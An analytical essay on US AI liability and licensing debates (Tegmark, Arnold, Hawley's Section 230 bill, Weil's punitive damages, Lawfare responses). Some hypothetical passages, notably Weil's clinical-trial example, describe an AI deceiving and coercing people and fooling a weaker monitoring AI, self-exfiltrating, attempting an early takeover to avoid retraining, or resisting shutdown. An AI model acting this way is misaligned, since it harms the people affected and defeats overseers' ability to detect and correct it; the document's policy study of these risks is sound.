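The Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in March, wanted both licences and liability. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, gave its position in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark* (Tegmark, 2023) to one of the AI forums that Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer held that autumn. Tegmark wanted independent audits and a licence before any highly capable general-purpose system was deployed, and the developer would have to prove that the system was suitable. Systems far beyond human ability should not be licensed, he argued, until there were sufficient protocols to keep them in check.

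Tegmark wrote that developers of advanced general-purpose systems should also be liable for the harm their systems caused, because liability would align their profit motive with public safety. He wanted to rule out a Section 230 defence even where a third party had written the prompt. But liability was the fourth of his five recommendations, after the licence, cybersecurity standards and a federal authority.

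Tegmark's main historical example was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Engineers at the company that developed the faulty mechanism had identified the problem beforehand, but the company had not told its customers. The United States then authorised no new nuclear plants for more than 30 years. Tegmark used this to argue that early regulation can protect an industry from the reaction to a disaster. The possibility of lawsuits had evidently not been enough to make the company warn its customers, though one accident proves little about liability.

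The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk, supported the senators' licensing plan and tried to fill its gaps. Its *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) proposes a fast-track exemption for models that clearly pose no catastrophic danger, such as those that forecast demand or detect fraud. It also asks Congress to give developers of advanced AI an explicit duty of care, because states' tests for who owes a duty to the public are complicated and their results are hard to predict.

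The group wanted strict liability for models that caused more than $100 million of tangible damage. It argued that any specific standard of care could be obsolete within a few years because AI changes so quickly. It also argued that when an AI system does that much damage, "it is fair to assume that the developer was careless." The second argument is weak, because a careful company can have a very large accident, and strict liability doesn't depend on carelessness anyway.

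The threshold would also produce odd results. A careful developer would owe nothing under negligence if its model caused $99 million of harm, but would owe the full amount if the harm reached $101 million. Its lawyers would have good reason to argue that one disaster was two. Hanson's reader had found the same difficulty in his formula.

In 2024 the Future of Life Institute proposed thresholds based on the amount of computation used to train a model, which can be measured before anything goes wrong. Its example thresholds were about 10^23 and 10^25 arithmetic operations. Above the higher threshold, a model would need an independent audit and a licence, and its developer would face strict liability. Between the two, if a model caused harm, courts would presume that its developer had been negligent unless the developer proved otherwise.

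To justify strict liability, the institute applied the legal test for abnormally dangerous activities. Such an activity must be uncommon, and it must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Training the most advanced models fairly easily counts as uncommon, because only a few companies can do it. As evidence of the risk, the institute cited experts' warnings of catastrophe and the unexpected behaviour of existing systems. It also drew a comparison with a nuclear power plant, where a disaster is unlikely but would be extremely severe. Someone who doubts the experts' warnings has little reason to accept that comparison.

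The law can consistently license a system as fit for release and still treat it as abnormally dangerous, because a licence need only mean that the expected benefits outweigh the risks. Strict liability would then make the developer pay for any harm that still occurs.

### The Legal Priorities Project and the liability forum

Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project, a legal research group, proposed the most detailed liability plan. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Arnold (2023) asked Congress to make AI developers and some companies that deploy AI strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Arnold argued that existing law does too little to deter such misuse, because a court may find that the criminal's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation between the developer and the harm.

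Suppose criminals use an adapted version of a large developer's model to shut down a city's water supply and cause $500 million in damage. The criminals have no money, and the small company that adapted the model is worth $5 million. If the court accepts the developer's argument about causation, the city can recover at most 1% of its loss. Under Arnold's rule, the developer would have to pay.

Arnold also wanted joint and several liability, which lets a victim collect the whole sum from any one responsible company. The city could claim $500 million from the developer, and the companies could then argue over their shares. Some developers might use their bargaining power to add contract clauses that make smaller companies reimburse them. In a $4 million case, such a clause could make the small company pay the full amount, even though it had no way to fix the original model. Arnold therefore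 asked Congress to limit these clauses.

Stolen models raised a harder problem because anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. Arnold suggested making developers strictly liable for malicious use of weights that had been stolen or published. If the rule covered only stolen weights, a company could escape it by publishing them, but covering published weights could hurt open-source development, which Arnold regarded as a major source of innovation. Congress could limit the rule to the largest developers or let companies apply for a safe harbor.

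Another recommendation was strict liability for harm from AI systems that copy themselves out of a company's control, alter themselves or pursue goals of their own. These behaviors overlap with Hanson's eight conditions, though Arnold did not propose multiplying the damages.

In the statement, Arnold argued that if a harm is hard to contain or repair, such as the collapse of a financial system or the escape of an AI system, the law should require more work beforehand to find the danger. If a company can contain and repair the harm, the law should encourage it to detect the problem quickly and fix it. Congress would set minimum standards for testing and safeguards, and an agency would update them. Arnold also wanted any federal law to preserve state lawsuits, because courts could keep adjusting the standard of care as new harms appeared.

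Arnold presented these ideas on 8 November at Schumer's sixth forum, on privacy and liability. Each subject had one hour, according to Schumer's opening remarks in Vote Smart's *Statements From The Sixth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Other participants saw less need for new law. In *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, Castro opposed liability for online services that use AI where nearly identical services without AI have none. The consumer group Public Knowledge wanted lawmakers to start with the harm and check whether an existing liability regime already covered it. That works reasonably well for a faulty medical device, but Arnold's water-supply case shows that an existing regime can cover a harm and still leave the victim with almost nothing.

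### The objection in December

The Section 230 bill had been in the Senate Commerce Committee since June. On 13 December, Hawley asked the full Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which lets a bill through without a recorded vote if no senator objects. The Congressional Record printed the debate under the title of the defence bill before the Senate that day, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

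Hawley stressed that his bill contained no regulation or new standards. He said it only put AI companies in the same position as other companies, and gave the example of Johnson & Johnson, which stopped putting asbestos in baby powder after people sued. He overstated the law when he claimed that parents could not sue if a chatbot encouraged their child to commit suicide. The reach of Section 230 was unsettled, and by his own account the companies had denied that it protected them. The bill would still have helped such parents by sparing them a long argument over immunity before a court considered what the chatbot had done.

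Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He complained first that the committee had not heard testimony on the bill, debated it or amended it. He also thought it would let trial lawyers sue every technology company over AI and would weaken the United States against China. He said American AI start-ups had attracted $38 billion that year, more than 14 times the investment in Chinese AI companies. But investors had put in that money while nobody knew whether Section 230 covered generative AI, so the figure is weak evidence of what the bill would have done.

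Hawley reminded Cruz that he had said at an earlier hearing that opening the courts might be better than finding a thousand ways to regulate technology companies. Cruz replied that he was still "quite open" to using liability, but in a focused way, and mentioned harm to children and online censorship as suitable targets.

Outside the Senate, the technology policy group TechFreedom organised a letter against the bill. Akin Gump's *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) lists the industry group Chamber of Progress, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation among the other signatories. The signatories considered the bill a threat to free expression, content moderation and innovation. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that also signed, published the letter's argument that the bill defined generative AI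 broadly enough to include autocomplete and autocorrect.

The bill's wording did create a problem. If a review site offered to finish its users' sentences and a diner accepted a suggestion while writing a false review, the restaurant's lawyers could argue that the site had used generative AI and lost its protection. A narrower bill could have covered only claims about what the AI system itself wrote. That would have addressed much of the objection about autocomplete, though probably not the fear of expensive lawsuits against chatbot companies.

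Licensing made less progress. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, but he and Hawley did not turn the framework into a full bill that year. In May 2024, Schumer's working group published a roadmap that called for accountability when AI harms consumers but left most of the legislative work to committees. The Future of Life Institute complained that this could delay regulation until it was too late.

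The liability bill's failure is therefore easier to explain than licensing's. The liability bill had a text, so opponents could criticize its breadth, the lack of committee work, and its possible effects on speech and on competition with China. Licensing would have required a new agency and detailed rules about which models it covered, and the senators never put a bill with those provisions to a vote. Cruz said in the December debate that a heavy government hand in regulating AI would be dangerous, so he would presumably have opposed licensing, but he did not block it that day.

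This only weakly supports the idea that liability is politically easier than licensing. Cruz accepted liability in principle but still blocked a bill that would only have removed an uncertain defence. Strict liability or compulsory insurance would have burdened the companies much more.

### The senators' later bills

In the Congress that began in January 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, which dealt with copyrighted work and personal data. In the announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans*, Blumenthal argued that consumers needed their own legal remedies and should not have to rely on government enforcement alone. The senators had proposed a private right to sue alongside licensing in 2023 for the same reason.

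Hawley also joined Dick Durbin, a Democrat from Illinois, on the AI LEAD Act, which comes closer to a liability-first proposal. The bill would let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the federal attorney general sue over harmful AI systems in federal court. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *AI LEAD Act*, the bill relies on liability rather than prescribed steps to make developers design their products safely. A company that deploys someone else's system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system.

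Encode AI endorsed the bill. Under its earlier name, Encode Justice, the group had joined the Future of Life Institute in writing *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, which supported a federal licensing regime like the one Hawley and Blumenthal proposed in 2023. Encode was willing to support a liability bill without licensing, though its endorsement does not mean that it had given up on licensing.

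## Gabriel Weil's punitive damages for risks that could never be paid for

The Senate bills would have let more victims sue, but no victim can collect more than a company and its insurers have. In January 2024, Weil proposed a way around that limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil 2024). He argued that courts should "pull forward" the liability for a catastrophe into smaller cases, where they can still make someone pay. If an AI system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could have done far worse, the company would pay for both the harm and the larger risk.

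Weil worked mainly on climate law, but he had known about the debate over AI and extinction for more than a decade. Hanson had offered liability as a rule that people could accept whatever they thought of the danger. Weil took the proposal to people already worried about it, in posts on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many safety advocates write. Nora Ammann linked to the posts from the Alignment Forum, a site for technical safety research. The only commenter there wondered if the idea was "so obviously good it's rarely discussed". Readers of the posts, the researcher Cristian Trout, and Daniel Filan, who interviewed Weil for AXRP, raised more searching objections.

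### The decision to build

Weil's first complaint about current law is that negligence cases seldom consider whether a system should have been built or released at all. If someone driving a heavy SUV hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a small car would have done. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil applied this to a developer that completes all the standard tests before releasing a model. If someone then gets past the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam, the developer probably owes nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold.

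A company that skipped a precaution its rivals routinely take would still be liable for negligence. But a victim has to name the precaution that would have prevented the injury, and for many failures of advanced AI nobody knows what that is. Product liability poses a similar problem, because a victim who blames a product's design has to show that a reasonable alternative existed.

Under strict liability the victim does not have to prove negligence, so a developer has a reason not to release a system whose expected harm exceeds its expected profit. Weil told AXRP that applying strict liability was a relatively modest request to make of courts, since they would only be adding a new case to the existing category of abnormally dangerous activities, but he did not expect them to do it unprompted.

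Courts would also have to interpret foreseeability broadly. Nobody can predict exactly how a misaligned system (one that pursues goals its makers did not intend) will hurt someone. Most victims would lose if courts required that much foresight, but would win if courts asked only whether the developer could foresee that its system might pursue a goal by forbidden means.

### Harm too large for compensation

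Strict liability does not help with uninsurable risks, because nobody could collect the damages. Even a million deaths, at $10 million each, would mean $10 trillion in damages, far more than any AI company and its insurers could pay.

Weil gave AXRP the example of a company with a one in a million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of making $100 billion. At $10 million a life, the risk has an expected cost to the world of $80 billion, which exceeds the company's expected gain of $50 billion, so the world should refuse the bet. But a company worth $100 billion has an expected loss of only about $100,000 from the same risk, plus whatever value its owners put on their own survival, so going ahead makes financial sense for it.

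Weil proposes charging for the risk when the same decision leads to a smaller accident. As in Hanson's scheme, somebody must have suffered harm. The punitive damages would then equal the expected cost of the uninsurable catastrophes that the company risked by training and deploying the system.

The upper limit of insurable harm is an open question. Weil's paper puts it at $1 trillion, but in the interview he preferred to start closer to $10 billion, which he understood to be the size of the largest available policies, and let companies prove that they could buy more coverage. A company with a $100 billion policy would owe punitive damages only for the risk of harms above $100 billion.

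In almost every American state, a lawsuit over a death does not recover the value of the dead person's life to that person. The family sues for its own losses, and the estate sues for medical bills, pain and lost wages before death. A quick and painless extinction would leave no bills and no surviving family, so a court that applied the rule very literally would value it at zero, which could reduce the punitive damages to nothing. Weil doubted that any court persuaded by the rest of his argument would do this, but he still wanted legislatures to change the rule.

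### The clinical trial

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, gives the example of a company that uses an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough people honestly. Instead of telling anyone, it deceives and pressures people into taking part, and fools a second, weaker AI system that was supposed to monitor it. The drug makes the participants seriously ill, and they sue.

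The system was plainly misaligned, but its misalignment came to light in a way that harmed a limited number of people. Its only goal may have been to finish the trial, or it may not have understood its situation well enough to wait for a better opportunity. The people who deployed it presumably believed it was safe. Weil argues that they could not have been sure it would fail in this relatively minor way.

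Suppose 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, and the jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion.

- Compensation comes to 100 × $100,000, or $10 million.
- The uninsurable risk is worth 0.2% of $1 trillion, or $2 billion.
- Dividing the $2 billion among 100 participants gives each of them $20 million in punitive damages.

The company pays $2.01 billion, of which less than 0.5 per cent is compensation. A participant receives $20.1 million for a $100,000 injury. Like Hanson, Weil would not give all the money to the victims. He suggests diverting part of the punitive damages into an AI safety fund, which wouldn't weaken the deterrent because the company pays the same amount whoever receives it.

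### Dividing the award among victims

The participants in the trial all suffered the same harm for the same reason. For less tidy cases, Weil (2024), in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages to Mitigate Catastrophic AI Risk*, gave a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages:

*S* = *N* × (*CP*/*CT*) × (*EP*/*EA*)

*N* is the expected cost of the uninsurable catastrophes, $2 billion in the example. (Hanson used the same letter for his count of conditions.) *CP* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *CT* is the total expected harm that the company could compensate. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's type of injury moves with the uninsurable risk, and *EA* is the average of *EP* over all compensable injuries.

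*EP* and *EA* are elasticities. If a precaution that halves a type of injury also halves the chance of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If it cuts the chance of catastrophe by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2.

Suppose the same system also enters some doses wrongly, causing another 100 people $100,000 of harm each. Stopping an AI system from deceiving people probably does much more to prevent a catastrophe than correcting its arithmetic. If the elasticities are 0.9 for the deception and 0.1 for the dosing errors, the average is 0.5. Each deceived participant then gets $18 million in punitive damages, and each wrongly dosed participant gets $2 million. The total is still $2 billion, because the elasticities only affect how it is divided among the victims.

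### Hanson's checklist and Weil's estimate

Under Hanson's formula, the company would owe $88 million for the original trial, far less than Weil's $2.01 billion, if the fixed sum were $1 million, the multiplier were 2, and three of his eight conditions were present (say agency, deception and negligent monitoring). Reaching Weil's figure with three conditions would require a multiplier of about 5.7.

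Weil told AXRP that Hanson had wanted a fixed formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. He doubted it would, because many of the conditions are matters of degree, and a jury would still have to decide what to do with a system that was "sorta kinda self-improving". He also saw no good reason to weight every condition equally. His own formula starts from the size of the risk, which is what the damages are supposed to reflect, but he admitted its terms are hard to estimate.

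As a compromise, Filan suggested that researchers spend a year looking for a checklist that would give roughly the same answers as Weil's formula and leave juries little to decide. Weil thought such a checklist would be very valuable if anyone could produce it. A legislature could write it into law, whereas courts would probably treat it only as a possible recommendation from an expert witness. Until someone produces one, the choice is between a number that is fairly easy to calculate but may have little to do with the danger and one that is meant to reflect the danger but can't be calculated with confidence.

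### If near misses are rare

In the clinical trial, the damages match the risk only if the company is sure to face such a lawsuit. Suppose a near miss happens and leads to a successful suit only one time in ten. A company that deploys ten such systems, each creating a risk worth $2 billion, creates $20 billion of risk but expects to pay only a tenth of that, $2 billion.

The remedy, which Polinsky and Shavell proposed for injurers who often escape suit, is to divide the damages by the chance of having to pay them. The award in the trial would then rise to $20 billion, or $200 million for each participant. Whether Weil's formula does this depends on how *CT* is read. He defines it as the compensable harm a company could *expect* when it deployed the system, which makes the award ten times as large for a near miss with a one in ten chance of reaching court. But later in the same post he says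 that estimating *CT* means working out how much harm the system has *actually done*, since the company will have withdrawn it by then. On that reading the award stays at $2 billion and the company underpays.

Even the first reading works only if the company can pay the larger award. The figures below exclude compensation and are for a company worth $100 billion that has created a $2 billion risk.

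| Chance of a successful near-miss suit | Scaled award | Expected payment if the award stays at $2 billion | Expected payment with the scaled award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $2 billion | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| 10% | $20 billion | $200 million | $2 billion |
| 1% | $200 billion | $20 million | $1 billion |
| 0.1% | $2 trillion | $2 million | $100 million |

Scaling the award helps a great deal when near misses are moderately rare, but if they are very rare, the judgment-proof problem returns because the defendant cannot pay the scaled award even for a near miss.

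By Weil's rule of thumb, if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable harm. With a $10 billion limit on insurance, that means a catastrophe of up to $10 trillion. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, the maximum falls to $100 billion. Covering extinction, valued at $80 quadrillion, would require eight million near misses for every extinction.

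A similar limit applies to the probability of extinction. For a company worth $100 billion, the award would equal everything it owns once the chance of extinction is about one in 800,000, even if a near miss is certain. A developer that raised the chance from one in a thousand to one in ten would pay no more, because the award at the lower risk would already bankrupt it. Many safety advocates put the danger well above one in 800,000, so for them the scheme amounts to a threat of bankruptcy after any near miss, with no extra penalty for making the danger worse.

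Safety advocates asked whether there would be any near misses. A reader of one of Weil's posts feared that the scheme would discourage only small incidents, and only if the offending company did not gain control of the future before the court case ended. On AXRP, Filan raised a similar worry with Weil, that a very capable system might either behave well or do something terrible and get away with it, with nothing in between.

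Weil answered that some dangerous systems would reveal the danger early. A system might have only a short-term goal and no reason to avoid being caught afterwards. Another might attempt a takeover before it was ready because it expected to be retrained with different goals if it waited. A developer can't be certain which kind of system it has. Even if its system would never cause a near miss, a slightly different one might have, so the developer still has some reason before release to fear a lawsuit.

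He added that the scheme does not strictly need any near misses, because companies only have to expect that a dangerous system would probably cause one before it caused a catastrophe. If they expect this and take enough care, no company ever has to pay the damages. Filan thought ten cases would be much better than one, since several verdicts would show companies roughly what to expect from juries.

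This is a reasonable answer for systems that are reckless or short-sighted. It does little about a patient system that understands its situation, the kind that worried Hanson's critics. Weil accepted this in a reply preserved in his comment history, telling the reader he was not sure any politically viable policy would do much about such risks. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) again conceded that his mechanism would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to give a warning. He suggested in his article for general readers that a backstop might be justified if there were strong evidence that near misses are unlikely. One such backstop would be to require official approval for AI systems, as the Food and Drug Administration does for drugs.

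### Preventing only the small incidents

A company might also learn to avoid near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. Suppose tests show that a new model deceives people. The developer can cheaply train it to stop telling the particular lies that the testers noticed, return to an earlier version and retrain it at greater cost, or wait for better tools to inspect what the model is doing, which may cost a great deal. Weil thought the cheap fix would almost certainly leave the underlying problem in place but might prevent the incidents that lead to lawsuits. He called this a Goodhart problem, after the observation that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

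He responds by giving heavy weight to the elasticities. A company would owe large punitive damages for an injury only if the sensible ways of preventing that injury would also have reduced the uninsurable risk. Under the formula, a cheap fix that halves the number of near misses without reducing the large risk also doubles the punitive damages in each remaining case. The company's total expected punitive damages stay the same, so it saves only on compensation, which is a smaller amount.

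This depends on *CT* meaning expected harm, because if the award were fixed at $2 billion, a company could halve its bill by halving its near misses. The scheme deals well with a cosmetic fix that prevents half of the related injuries, but badly with one that prevents all or nearly all of them. If a company prevents every related injury, no case arises in which a court could award punitive damages, and the company pays nothing for its catastrophic risk. If it prevents nearly all of them, it falls in the bottom rows of the table above, where the award is too large to collect.

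### Asking a jury for the odds

Someone also has to come up with the 0.2% figure. Weil expected each side to bring experts and the jury to choose between them, as it does when it puts a price on pain and suffering. In his view, juries don't have to be accurate in every case. If their errors are as likely to be too high as too low, companies will still expect to pay roughly the right amount.

Jury errors don't average out when awards exceed what a company can pay, because bankruptcy limits the payment when an award is too high, and so the excess can't make up for awards that are too low. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has created a risk worth $20 billion. If juries award $200 billion one time in ten and nothing otherwise, the average award is exactly right. But the company can pay only half of the large award, so its expected payment is $10 billion.

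The errors could easily be that large. If the plaintiffs' expert says the clinical-trial system had a 0.2% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe and the company's expert says 0.0002%, the punitive damages are either $2 billion or $2 million. A thousandfold gap would not be unusual among people who study AI risk.

Weil replied that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk. He added that a regulator has to make the estimate before any system has failed, and also has to know what companies should do about the danger. He is right, but a regulator can often use a rougher estimate. A rule that developers must keep an untested model off the internet may be worth having whether the chance of disaster is 0.2% or 0.002%, while Weil's damages would be 100 times higher in the first case.

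Weil asked technical researchers to narrow the range, mainly through model evaluations, which test what a system can do and tends to do. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the chance that the system could take it, and another the chance that it would if it could. A 10% chance that a system could disable a country's power grid, times a 2% chance that it would if it could, gives the 0.2% in the example. Adding up the expected harm from the routes tested gives a minimum for *N*, since the testers may have missed others. Weil also wanted researchers to consider general warning signs such as seeking power, resisting shutdown and colluding with other AI systems. He suggested that METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, might do this work, and offered to help interested researchers find funding.

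Weil's formula requires an elasticity for every type of injury that reaches court. The elasticity measures how far preventing that particular failure would also prevent a catastrophe. Many people were already trying to measure how dangerous AI systems are, but Filan thought researchers might not have considered this question.

The evaluators would have to be careful with hindsight, because Weil defined *N* as the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated at the time of training or deployment, with the information the company had or should have had. A near miss could help them decide which routes to examine, but he did not want it to change their estimates of how likely those routes were. Elsewhere he described what juries learn from a system's failure as an advantage of lawsuits. These positions are consistent if the failure serves only as evidence of what the company should have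 known. Jurors may find it hard to use the failure only in that way when they have just heard how an AI system coerced sick people.

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubted that any of this would produce a usable signal. He argued that courts' estimates would be improvised and highly variable, and that injuries correlated with uninsurable risks might be hard to find. A company facing such unpredictable awards might consider good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

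Trout preferred to charge developers before anything went wrong. The government would require a fee for each large training run, based on a regular survey of independent experts and the developers themselves. The survey would be scored with a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. If 30% of experts put the chance of a certain disaster at one in a thousand and the group had expected only 10% to say so, those experts would score well. In theory, respondents who expect most others to answer honestly do best by answering honestly themselves. To stop developers from understating the danger to save money, the government could ignore a developer's own answers when setting that developer's fee.

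The fee has a clear advantage over Weil's damages because developers would pay it even if no near misses occurred. But it relies on experts who may disagree as widely as the witnesses at a trial, and Trout acknowledged that the survey method needed more testing. Weil separately objected to taxing AI systems by size, because two systems of the same size can pose very different dangers, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. Trout recommended that the fee depend on the computing power used in training, so a careful developer might pay about as much as a careless one.

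### Developers who do not believe in the risk

Damages discourage only companies that expect to pay them. Filan asked how to tell whether most of the risk came from companies ignoring harm to others or misjudging the danger. Weil called this a fair critique. He thought liability alone would make developers who already feared extinction more cautious, but would not much worry Meta, whose chief AI scientist at the time, Yann LeCun, did not really believe in extinction risk. Weil proposed requiring liability insurance, so that developers would also have to satisfy a more cautious insurer before release.

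A harder case is a system that looks safe to everyone who examines it and then kills them. Weil said that no policy short of an outright ban would prevent this, and that expecting the law to do so was asking too much. Many advocates of a pause wanted a ban, so they could agree with him and treat his point as an argument for one, rather than as a limit on what to expect of the law.

### The limits on punitive damages

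Current American law would not allow the award in the clinical trial. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil described recklessness to AXRP as conduct so bad that even a normal unreasonable person would have avoided it. The company in his example believed its system was safe, so the participants would get their $100,000 each and no punitive damages unless they could show that the company had knowingly ignored a serious danger.

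The size of the award is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), which concerned a $145 million award against an insurance company, the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards significantly above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process, though it declined to set a fixed cap. The clinical-trial award is 200 times the compensation. If it were limited to nine times the compensation, each participant would receive $900,000 in punitive damages and the company would pay $90 million, 4.5% of the risk it created.

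The Court compares punitive damages with the harm that occurred, but Weil wants them to cover harm that was only risked, so the conflict grows as the actual harm shrinks. If the same system had injured only ten people before someone stopped it, the risk would still be valued at $2 billion, but the ratio would be 2,000 to one. Increasing the award to account for near misses that never reach court would raise the ratio further.

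Weil noted that some precedents support high multiples, and he hoped that a statute might meet part of the Court's concern by giving companies clear notice of what they could owe. Clear notice might not persuade judges who think a $2 billion punishment is too large for $10 million of harm. Trout thought the scheme might violate due process, and objected that it would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil agreed that courts could not easily relax the rules on punitive damages for AI alone, but he expected little effect elsewhere, because regulation already displaces many lawsuits over other catastrophic risks.

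Filan said he was nervous because Polinsky and Shavell had made their economic case for punitive damages decades earlier and courts had still not adopted it. "You should be," Weil replied. He said many lawyers see punitive damages as a way for society to express disapproval, which makes it natural to require malice or recklessness. He still wanted lawyers to try the argument in court, because getting even one state to accept it would be very valuable.

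### From courts to legislatures

Weil's original paper already included a role for legislatures, which could require insurance, set up the safety fund and announce the rules before the first accident. By August 2024 he was relying on legislatures much more heavily. He wrote that his case for liability "should not be mistaken for an argument for judge-made law", because developers need to know the rules before making their decisions, and courts might take too long to establish them.

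Legislatures may not be much more willing. Weil told AXRP that statutes making it easier to sue almost never pass, and that many of the state legislators he had spoken to feared opposition from technology companies. He suggested that Californians could vote on strict liability in a ballot initiative, though he thought punitive damages would be harder to put to voters. He mainly hoped that a future crisis would make lawmakers consider a ban or a pause, and that liability would then look like the moderate option.

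Weil was still presenting the scheme two years later. Harvard College (2026) listed a talk by him for 27 February 2026, and the summary in the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* has the same main elements: strict liability, insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks. Of the three, only the insurance requirement would make a developer pay before anyone was hurt.

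## The dispute over whether tort law should lead AI governance or fill its gaps

Weil wanted liability to lead the governance of AI. In May 2024, three researchers who also worried about serious harm from AI argued in the online publication Lawfare that liability could only fill gaps in governance. They were Matthew van der Merwe and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group in Oxford, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who taught law at Yale. Weil replied in Lawfare in August. Both sides thought developers should face lawsuits, but they disagreed about how much a government should also tell developers to do.

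### What lawsuits add to regulation

Van der Merwe and colleagues pointed out that the United States had hardly any regulation of frontier AI and might not get an adequate system soon, since that would probably take an act of Congress. Tort law already applied, so it could serve as a stopgap. They also wanted tort law to keep a role after Congress acted.

One reason was that courts can respond to accidents nobody planned for. Suppose an agency writes testing rules for chatbots, and developers then start selling AI agents that manage bank accounts. The rules may not mention theft, but a court can still consider whether the developer of an agent that steals was careless. Companies may also find it harder to influence courts in fifty states than one agency. Van der Merwe and colleagues added that industry groups have long lobbied for "tort reform", meaning laws that restrict lawsuits.

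Lawsuits also make it more expensive to break a safety rule, because courts treat the violation as strong evidence of negligence. Suppose skipping a required test saves a developer $20 million. If the regulator catches half of such violations and imposes a $10 million fine each time, the expected cost is $5 million and the developer skips the test. If skipping it also adds a 5% chance of losing a $500 million lawsuit, the expected cost rises to $30 million and the developer runs the test.

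Obeying the rules does not normally protect a company from being sued. A company that meets the legal minimum but neglects a precaution its rivals take can still lose in court. Van der Merwe and colleagues were therefore wary of liability shields for companies that comply with regulation. A shielded company has little reason to do more than the rules require, and they feared that safety practices would stop improving while the field was still young.

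### Where lawsuits fall short

Their first problem was causation. As Arnold had told the Senate, a developer can escape liability when a criminal misuses its system. Victims have a better chance if the developer could have foreseen the crime, and the companies' public warnings about misuse would help victims show that. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable shootings, and states could split over AI in the same way.

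Weil expected harm from AI to be easier to trace than harm from climate change, where nobody can connect a particular flood to a particular tonne of carbon dioxide. That is a good reason to prefer liability to a tax on AI, but it is a weaker reply to van der Merwe and colleagues, who were comparing liability with safety rules.

They noted the familiar problem that companies may be unable to pay for very large harms, and added that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they consider an "enormous" or "indeterminate" bill unfair. Weil agreed that existing law fails here, but his answer was the punitive damages for near misses that he had proposed in January. He worried that because they had cited his paper, readers would think he shared their conclusion. He conceded that tort law cannot handle political disinformation and election interference.

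Courts are also slow. A claim can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and most claims settle before a judge says anything that would guide the next case. Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that the prospect of a long lawsuit can make companies careful. Weil turned to legislatures partly because of the delay. In *Liability for AI Harms*, a 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained that courts cannot announce a policy before a case reaches them.

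Weil's version of liability depends on legislatures almost as much as a licensing system does. Relying on them is sensible, but it gives up one of liability's practical attractions. The podcast's host, Nathan Labenz, had introduced liability as an established body of law that could adapt to AI without new legislation.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also described a version of the winner's curse, the tendency of the most optimistic bidder to win an auction and overpay. Suppose five companies consider building the same system, which has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. They estimate the chance at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3.5%, which average out to the true 2%. If each expects a profit of $80 million before damages, only the first goes ahead, because it expects to pay $50 million in damages. The true expected cost is $200 million. A safety rule would require the same precautions of all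 five, whatever their estimates.

Weil's remedy was again compulsory insurance. A developer could deploy its system only if it had insurance or could raise enough capital from investors to do without it. He admitted that this was "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and ex ante regulation. An insurer that can stop a deployment by refusing cover has much of the power of a licensing authority.

### The cost to innovation

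Strict liability can also stop developers from building useful AI systems, because developers do not collect all the benefits they create. Suppose a system would earn its developer $100 million, bring other people $300 million of benefits and cause $150 million of expected harm. Society would gain $250 million, but a developer who had to pay for the harm would lose $50 million and would not build the system.

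Weil would have the government reward the benefits of AI through grants, prizes or tax credits, and still charge for the harm. In principle, this gives the right incentives for both. But officials would have to know which AI projects deserve the money, and Weil doubts they understand the technology well enough to write safety rules.

His argument about safety research was stronger. A regulator can require precautions that people already understand, but nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. Developers that will have to pay for accidents have a reason to look for better methods, while those that only have to follow rules or avoid negligence can stop once they comply. Van der Merwe and colleagues agreed that strict liability gives developers an especially clear reason to go beyond the rules, but they thought the right mixture of strict liability and negligence needed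 more study.

They also doubted whether judges and juries could assess technical evidence, especially when many of the leading experts have close ties to the companies. Weil replied that under strict liability, courts would not have to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care, though he accepted that the punitive damages he proposed would be harder to assess.
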